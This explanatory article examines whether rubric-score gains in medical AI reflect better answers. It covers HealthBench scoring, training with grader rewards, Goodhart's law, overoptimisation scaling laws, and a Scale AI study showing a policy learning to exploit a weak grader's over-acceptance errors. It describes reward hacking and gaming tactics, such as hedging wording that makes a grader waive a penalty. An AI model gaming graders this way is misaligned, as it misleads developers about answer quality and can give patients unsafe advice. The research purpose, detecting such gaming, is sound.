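# Gaming the Grader: Whether Rubric Gains in Medical AI Reflect Better Answers

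## How medical answers are scored with rubrics and how models are trained on the scores

In the evaluation of medical AI, a rubric is a checklist for one question. Each criterion on the checklist names something a good answer should contain or avoid and carries a number of points. A language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria are added to give a score. Developers use the scores to compare finished models and, increasingly, as the reward when they train new ones. A model in training can raise its score by giving better medical advice or by picking up habits that happen to earn points from one particular grader and checklist, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

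### From exams to checklists

For years, medical models were usually tested with multiple-choice exams. The Med-PaLM models reached 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States licensing exam. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) recounts this history and repeats the common criticism that such exams measure recall and single-step reasoning. Scores are also close to full marks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report that DR. INFO, the clinical assistant made by their company Synduct, scored 95.4% on licensing-exam questions in an internal test.

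Patients ask open-ended questions and leave out facts, and a good reply may have to ask for those facts, say how urgent the problem is, or admit that nobody can tell from a message. Comparing a reply with a single reference answer does not work well because several different replies to the same patient can be clinically appropriate, as *MedRealMM* (2026) notes of Chinese online consultations. Having physicians read every reply costs too much to repeat for each new model. With a rubric, physicians write the criteria once and a grader applies them to any number of answers. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe this as the dominant answer to the cost problem, but they criticize researchers for putting nearly all their effort into scoring models and very little into checking whether the rubric is a valid instrument.

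### HealthBench and its versions

The best-known medical rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to launch coverage in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark, which has 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the next reply.

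Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 as the grader and reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Other research groups often use a different grader, usually a cheaper one, so HealthBench scores in different papers may come from different graders.

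HealthBench has four versions. OpenAI launched the full set with two subsets, Consensus and Hard, and in April 2026 added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses of a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the Professional examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The last column below gives one model's scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), on a scale of 0 to 100 and corrected for answer length.

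| Version | Conversations | What it contains | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | The full set | 51.4 |
| Consensus | 3,671 | Conversations with at least one criterion that physicians validated by consensus | 94.7 |
| Hard | 1,000 | Conversations on which leading models did badly at launch | 22.9 |
| Professional | 525 | Consultations, documentation and medical research for clinicians | 38.4 |

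The same model can therefore score near the top or bottom of the scale depending on the version, so a headline score labeled only "HealthBench" is hard to interpret. Professional also differs from the other versions in having only about two criteria per conversation (1,135 in total, by Dixit and Hosseini's count), so a single verdict by the grader can change a conversation's score a lot.

### The scoring formula

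For conversation $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be the points of criterion $j$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader judges that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The score is

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},0)}$$

An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including penalties, divided by the sum of the positive points only. A perfect answer therefore scores 1. An answer that meets a negative criterion loses points because it did something the physician warned against.

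Suppose a parent writes that their three-week-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. The model replies that 38 °C or more counts as a fever at this age and that the parent should take the baby to an emergency department now. It also advises against a cold bath and states a dose of paracetamol the parent can give before leaving.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
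| Tells the parent to seek urgent emergency assessment | +10 | yes | +10 |
| States the correct fever threshold | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Asks about feeding | +5 | no | 0 |
| Advises against cold baths | +3 | yes | +3 |
| Gives a drug dose without asking the baby's age | −8 | yes | −8 |

The counted points come to 10 and the positive points to 23, so the score is 10/23, or 0.43. Without the dose it would have been 18/23, or 0.78. The last criterion is slightly off as worded, since the parent has already given the age; a literal grader will apply it to any dose that comes without the question, and the table does the same. Real rubrics may well have plenty of such slips. When Dixit and Hosseini asked five language models to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, a majority of the five marked 55.9% of its criteria as misaligned with the request or too rigid. (These are models' opinions of the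 criteria, and no physician checked them.)

An answer that gave only the dose would score −8/23. Papers treat negative scores differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it calls the official protocol, which lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations to the range 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order of steps for HealthBench Professional. The pseudocode of Ravichandran and colleagues instead sets every negative score to zero before averaging.

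One of their examples shows the difference. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint bleed is not stopping and that the blood pressure is falling. DR. INFO's answer mentioned fluid resuscitation (+7) but did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it missed the 10 points for doing so and received a 10-point penalty for the omission. It also missed 8 points because it gave no specific dose of clotting factor. The answer scores −3/25, or −0.12, which becomes 0 under the Synduct rule. Raising negative scores to 0 before averaging can never lower the average, and it could raise it noticeably on the Hard set, where bad scores are common. Ravichandran and colleagues compare DR. INFO's 0.68 on Hard with a published 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If they scored answers as their pseudocode does and OpenAI did not, some of that gap comes from the difference in scoring.

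### Training on the grader's verdicts

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to raise a rubric score. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and receives a reward for each, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code, but medical advice has no such check. An older substitute, a reward model that learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers, tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting.

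Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the alternative that most later work builds on, which is to make the rubric score itself the reward. Their team at Scale AI took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, 7.5 criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis. Its rubric has 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, 5 for using the right formula, and smaller amounts for showing the steps. GPT-4o-mini then served as the training grader, the grader whose verdicts are the reward. In one variant it judged each criterion separately and the reward was

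$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $c_j$ equal to 1 for a criterion that the answer meets. This is nearly the HealthBench formula. The difference is that Gunjal and colleagues phrase the penalties positively ("avoids misinformation"), so all weights are positive and the reward stays between 0 and 1. In a second variant the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, and this did better.

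The training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the grader scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. If all the answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from that question.

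So GRPO responds to differences in reward, whatever caused them. Suppose a group contains only two answers to the infant-fever question, scored 0.78 and 0.43. The first gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1, so every feature of the first answer becomes somewhat more likely, including its tone, layout and closing sentence as well as its omission of a dose. Over many questions, the effects on irrelevant features should cancel out, unless the grader consistently gives higher scores to answers with one of those features.

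The best of the resulting models scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models whose reward was a 1–10 rating from a grader with no rubric. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so this figure alone cannot show whether the answers got better or just fit GPT-4o-mini's grading more closely. There is some evidence that rubric training does improve answers. A related set of models, trained with rubrics for science questions, improved by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where a grader's preferences hardly affect the score. The medical models had no equivalent check against physicians' judgement.

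### Raising a score without training on it

A developer can also raise a rubric score without any rubric-based training. The simplest way is to sample many answers to each question, have the grader score them, and keep the best. Suppose a model asks about feeding in one reply out of four. The chance that at least one of 16 replies asks is 99%, so the kept reply nearly always gets those 5 points, although the model has not changed.

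Prompts and settings also affect scores. Telling a model to list warning signs and end with a question will earn points on many rubrics. So will a higher verbosity setting, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length for this reason. Changing the set-up around a model can raise its score more than switching to a new model does. The same model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that includes a search of the medical literature. The Decoder noted that it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Access to the literature could easily make answers better, so there is no reason to dismiss the gain.

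Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If they score every checkpoint on a rubric benchmark and release the one with the highest score, the grader has influenced the released model even if its scores were never used in the training reward. A claim that a model "did not train on" a benchmark does not rule out this kind of selection.

### Proxy, target and gaming

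All of these methods try to raise the score in the hope that quality will rise with it. It may not, because of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure that tracks quality when nobody is optimising for it tends to stop doing so once people or training algorithms are. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) traces the idea to a 1975 work by the economist Goodhart. Researchers call the measure being optimised the proxy and what it stands for the true objective, or target. Here the proxy is the rubric score, and the target is the quality of the medical answer, meaning whether it is correct, safe and useful to the person who asked.

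Gaming is a rise in the proxy without a matching rise in the target. The term implies no intention on the model's part. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the earlier literature as placing the gap in the proxy, not in the optimiser's intent. Reward hacking is gaming that arises because training rewards the proxy. Some researchers use a stricter definition, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes to Skalse and colleagues, in which the true objective has to get worse. That is too narrow for medical benchmarks, because a developer who announces a 20-point gain is claiming better answers, and the claim is wrong if the answers only stayed as good as before.

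The infant-fever answer's score of 0.43 can rise through genuine improvement, gaming, or a mixture of the two. If the model drops the paracetamol dose after training, the score rises to 0.78 and the advice is safer, so the improvement is genuine. If the model instead keeps the dose but adds that "dosing always depends on age", and the grader mistakes this for a question about age and waives the penalty, the score also rises to 0.78. The parent still reads the same dose, so the whole rise is gaming. If the model drops the dose and also ends with "How is the baby feeding?", just after telling the parent to leave for hospital, the score rises to a perfect 1.0. This rise is a mixture, because eight of the 13 extra points come from safer advice and five come from a sensible question that probably changes nothing at that point in the message.

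In the waived-penalty case, the grader made a mistake that a more careful grader would catch. In the feeding case, every verdict is correct. The flaw is in the checklist, which gives points for the question wherever it appears, so a more accurate grader would not expose it.

Checklists also have gaps. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) points out that a rubric score shows that an answer meets the criteria, not that it is free of clinically important errors. A dangerous statement loses no points if no criterion covers it. A majority of Dixit and Hosseini's five models flagged 89.1% of the conversations in HealthBench Professional as lacking a criterion that the request called for. The share of rubrics classed as "hackable", meaning that they allow a high score without a materially better answer, ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% depending on the model. Having a model read a rubric is evidently a poor way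 to find out whether it invites gaming. It is more reliable to optimise against the rubric and then measure the answers by some other means.

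## Why optimising a score can stop improving what it measures

When researchers optimise against a score and check the answers independently, they often find that quality rises at first, then levels off or falls even as the score keeps climbing. Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, which differ in their causes and in the damage they do.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four variants, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

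Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the score. If the score equals quality plus random error, choosing the highest score also favours replies whose scores the error raised. Suppose a model writes 16 nearly identical replies to the parent of the feverish baby, each saying "go to hospital if he seems worse". The grader accepts that as urgent referral in some replies and rejects it in others. The top-scoring reply may be just one of those in which the grader accepted the phrase. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no practical measure is exact.

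Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those used to establish that the score tracks quality. Among ordinary replies, one that lists four warning signs is usually better than one that lists a single sign. A model trained hard on criteria that reward listing warning signs might list 25, and a tired parent could miss the instruction to leave for hospital now. The link between score and quality may always have been a rough approximation, or it may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

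In causal Goodhart, the feature that earns points correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. A model that knows the current guideline on infant fever tends to both name it and give the right advice. If a criterion gives points for naming a guideline, training can teach the model to insert the name without improving its advice. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

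Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. A hospital that buys whichever assistant has the highest HealthBench score gives vendors a reason to tune their prompts to HealthBench, whether or not this helps patients. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the (possibly untrue) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, after which people started breeding cobras.

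The variants often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on an online forum, objects that the label "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" doesn't feel like what the original law described. The second objection has some merit, because simple noise makes a score overstate an improvement but doesn't make further optimisation harmful, as a short calculation shows.

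### How much of a best-of-n gain is error

Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers. Let the score be $S=Q+E$, where $Q$ is quality and $E$ is the grader's error. Assume that the two are independent, that both follow a normal distribution, and that the error averages zero. If $\mu$ is the average quality, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

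The fraction is the share of the answer's advantage that comes from quality, and the rest is error. If quality and error have equal variance, half of the advantage is error.

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answer scores 25 points above average, but its quality is 12.5 points above average. If the error's standard deviation is instead a third of that of quality, its variance is a ninth as large, and error accounts for a tenth of the kept answer's score advantage. The table gives the average gains in points for both cases.

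| Answers sampled | Score gain, equal variances | Quality gain, equal variances | Score gain, small error | Quality gain, small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 16 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 30.8 |

Scores rise more with the noisier grader, but answer quality improves less, so a developer who compared the two graders by score gain would choose the wrong one. With either grader, though, quality keeps rising as the developer samples more answers, and the share of error stays the same.

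This depends on the errors having a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the grader is exact except for one flaw: one answer in 100, good or bad, contains wording that it misreads, and the misreading adds 60 undeserved points. With 16 samples there is a 15% chance that such an answer is among them, and the kept answer is on average about 15 points better than a typical one. With 100 samples the chance is 63% and the quality gain drops to about 11 points. With 200 it is about 8. The score gain rises throughout. (By 1,000 samples the quality gain is back to about 15, because roughly ten answers now contain the wording and the best of those wins.)

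In this model, further selection can become harmful with a grader that is right about 99% of answers, but never with one that is typically off by several points on every answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They show that over-optimising a measure can be either useless for the true goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law), depending on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, which is how often very large errors occur. We can learn little about that tail from a grader's average rate of agreement with physicians.

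### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

The standard experiment on this problem predates medical rubrics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how true quality changes as a model is optimised further against a learned reward. Measuring true quality with people would have taken too many labels, so the OpenAI team used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward along the way.

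To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity is zero when the optimised model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the starting model, and it grows as the two come apart. For best-of-n selection it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The curves turned out simplest in terms of its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

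$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold reward relative to the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the $\alpha$ term describes a steady gain and the $\beta$ term describes a loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold reward peaked. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-n selection would work best at $d=2$, or about 150 samples, and every further sample would make the selected answer worse on average.

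The team chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues derive the same split between quality and noise as the calculation above, and they point out that this kind of noise cannot make the curve turn down. They read the shortfall in $\alpha$ as regressional Goodhart and attribute most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation pushes the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Their example is a proxy that learned to favour longer answers and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They did not separately test this interpretation of the fitted curves.

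Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger language model started from a better position, so it gained less from optimisation, and its gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance. The team also tried a common precaution, subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In their set-up it worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so $d$ cannot serve as a common scale for all methods.

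These were GPT-3-era models, so the constants can't be relied on for medical training in 2026. The gold reward was also a model's output, and as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment could not detect any gap between that output and what people really want. The design has lasted, though. Both the proxy and a reference that plays no part in the optimisation score the same answers, and the medical experiments in the next section plot the same pair of curves.

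### Retests with newer methods

By 2024 many developers had switched to direct alignment methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. These methods can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the limit on that movement was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse.

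Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the hump. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Many different models fit a finite set of preference pairs equally well, and some of them give high probability to answers unlike any in the data. GPT-4's judgements stand in for those of human readers here, and the two can differ.

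*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The largest gold gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this quantity rises by only 41% when $M$ goes from a thousand to a million. The fit is excellent, but for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fits almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy.

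Their theory gives an upper bound on the quality gain,

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, moving the model further cannot raise the bound, because the preference data hold too little information to say which of the remaining answers are better. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to choosing among random normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the best-of-n calculation above. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, and no human supplied any preferences. A rubric grader also doesn't learn its task from $M$ comparisons, so the bound gives no stopping point for rubric training. Combining several reward models into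 an ensemble can soften the decline, as Aouad and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work.

### What makes a proxy hackable

The experiments measure particular proxies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* asks whether any imperfect proxy could be safe to optimise without limit. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

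$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy score is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the answers worse, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot, and the same reasoning applies to a checklist. Suppose a reply to the parent of an older child with a mild fever can contain three equally valuable pieces of advice: offer fluids, watch for a rash, and don't give two medicines that both contain paracetamol. If the rubric lists only fluids, a reply with that advice alone scores 1, while a reply with the other two pieces scores 0 despite being worth twice as much. The rubric is therefore hackable. If it omits only the paracetamol warning, no reply can score higher than a more valuable one. Omissions are harmless here as long as the missing items together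 are worth no more than any one item on the list.

Even the longer rubric fails when a model's answers vary, as language models' answers do. Suppose model A always advises fluids and nothing else, while model B always gives the paracetamol warning but advises fluids only 90% of the time. The rubric scores A higher, with an average of 1 to B's 0.9, although B's replies are worth 1.9 on average and A's are worth 1.

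The main theorem generalises this. If a model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. This is because each behaviour contributes to the average reward in proportion to how often it occurs. If the proxy and the true reward put even slightly different relative values on two behaviours, some small change in the mix will raise one average and lower the other. The result still holds among policies that already score well on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an imperfect proxy that is unhackable.

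No medical rubric ranks every possible model exactly in line with patients' interests, so practically every medical rubric is hackable by this definition, and the label can't be used to tell good rubrics from bad ones. (Dixit and Hosseini use the word more loosely.) The theorem doesn't show that training will lead to the harmful trade. The definition includes policies that no training run would ever reach, and it treats a tiny loss of quality the same as a fatal one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation, and that they should validate a model trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

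### How far a rubric gain can be real

An imperfect score can still be worth optimising. In the equal-variance example, half of the score gain was error, but the answers still improved by 12.5 points. On Gao's curves, every step before the peak raised the gold reward. But a developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell where the peak is, because that score rises both before and after it.

The kind of error matters at least as much as the distance. If the grader's errors change at random each time it reads an answer, a second reading can detect them. The highest-scoring of 16 answers, 25 points above average at first, would be only about 12.5 points above average on regrading, which is its true advantage. In reinforcement learning, such errors mostly cancel over many answers and slow the training down. A consistent misreading remains on regrading, and training rewards it every time it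 occurs. Detecting it requires a different grader that doesn't make the same mistake.

Changing the grader also leaves flaws in the checklist unfixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the other, the learning environment has bugs or missing constraints, and the remedy is to repair the environment. A policy that only writes replies to patients has few ways to interfere with its environment, so most rubric problems are probably flaws in the scoring rule.

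The useful range can also differ between criteria in one rubric. In the infant-fever example, leaving out the paracetamol dose remains an improvement however long training continues, while earning the points for asking about feeding probably doesn't improve the answer even early in training.

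## Graders that credit criteria an answer does not meet

If a grader keeps making the same mistake, the model in training can learn to exploit it, and mistakes in the model's favour are more dangerous. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls it over-acceptance when a grader marks a criterion as met but the answer doesn't meet it, and over-rejection when the reverse happens. Over-acceptance rewards failures in training and inflates the scores of weak models on a benchmark. Over-rejection withholds points from a good answer, which can slow training but never rewards a failure. The paper argues this point without measuring it. The most detailed measurements come from a team at Scale AI.

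### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random errors mostly just slow training down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, give a formula for how much of the true signal survives them. Let $r^*$ be 1 if the answer really meets a criterion and 0 if not. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the grader accepts an unmet criterion and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a met one. The average verdict $\tilde r$ is then

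$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The constant $\rho^+$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves the true signal multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A grader that accepts 15% of unmet criteria ($\rho^+ = 0.15$) and rejects 25% of met ones ($\rho^- = 0.25$) still keeps 60% of the signal.

The formula no longer holds if the errors depend on something the policy controls. For example, if the grader accepts any answer that mentions the subject of a criterion, the policy can learn to mention the subject without meeting the criterion. In the studies Gupta and Joshi compare, errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. They also conclude that rubric graders err mostly by accepting answers they should reject. However, most of the tasks are mathematical, and 44 of the 46 studies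 that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### The Scale AI experiment

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with either a weak or a strong grader and had a panel of other models check the results. They did four main runs, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader, with otherwise identical settings. The medical runs used 12,519 training questions and the science runs 19,806. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. All the criteria had positive weights, so the reward was the share of points earned.

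The grader read the answer and the whole rubric in one call, then gave an explanation and a verdict for each criterion. It was instructed to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. It used the same rubrics and instructions as the training grader but had no influence on training. Any gap between the panel's score and the training score therefore comes from how the graders judged whether answers met the same criteria.

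The team chose the two training graders by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The figures below are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Over-accepts, medicine | Over-accepts, science | Over-rejects, medicine | Over-rejects, science | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
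| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

The team picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini is cheap and a realistic choice, and Gunjal and colleagues also used it.

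GPT-4o-mini's over-acceptance rate of 10.3% is a share of all its verdicts, including correct rejections, so the share of its acceptances that were wrong is higher. By the panel's verdicts, the untrained model earned about 29% of the available points on medical test questions. If roughly the same proportion of criteria were met in the comparison above, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 33 of every 100 criteria, and about 10 of those acceptances were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 31, of which about 5 were wrong. On this estimate, nearly a third of the weak grader's credit was undeserved before any training, compared with about a sixth of the strong grader's.

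### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from exploitation of the grader's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at the criteria for which the model had newly received credit and counted how many the panel rejected.

They did this for 300 test questions in each subject, at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N=1$ if the training grader marks a criterion as met at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $N=0$ otherwise. Let $J=1$ if all three panel models say that the current answer fails the criterion, and $J=0$ if even one of them accepts it. With $w$ for the criterion's points, and the sums running over all questions and criteria,

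$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The rate is the share of newly earned points that the whole panel rejects. The invented example below uses the feverish three-week-old and only positive criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel models accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department now | 10 | met | met | 3 |
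| Gives the fever threshold and explains why fever is more serious at this age | 5 | not met | met | 0 |
| Advises against cold baths | 3 | not met | met | 3 |
| Names at least three warning signs | 4 | not met | met | 1 |
| Asks about feeding | 5 | met | not met | 0 |

The training score rises from 15/27 to 22/27, or from 0.56 to 0.81. The grader newly credits the criteria on the threshold, cold baths and warning signs, which are worth 12 points together. The threshold criterion, worth 5 points, is the only one of these that the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. The rate excludes the emergency advice, which had already earned its points, and the feeding question, which is no longer credited.

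Two of the three panel models also reject the warning signs. Under a majority rule, the rate would be 9/12, or 75%. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require all three models to reject a criterion.

However, the rate could rise without any new gaming. The policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance even if the policy has learned nothing, and borderline verdicts are the most likely to flip. Once real improvement stops, these chance flips make up more of the new credit. Comparing the two graders is therefore more informative than the level of the rate in any one run.

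### What happened during training

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of each batch of newly earned points were for criteria that all three panel models marked as unmet.

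Training with the weak grader still helped at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-grader model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The training score kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, of both runs. These curves resemble Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves. In the strong-grader runs, the training score and the panel's score stayed close throughout.

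Random grading errors would have slowed the weak-grader model's improvement without stopping it. On the rough figures above, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of unmet medical criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones, so it would have preserved about 62% of the true signal, compared with 82% for GPT-OSS-120B. But the weak-grader model stalled while its training score kept rising, which suggests that it had learned to trigger some of the grader's errors.

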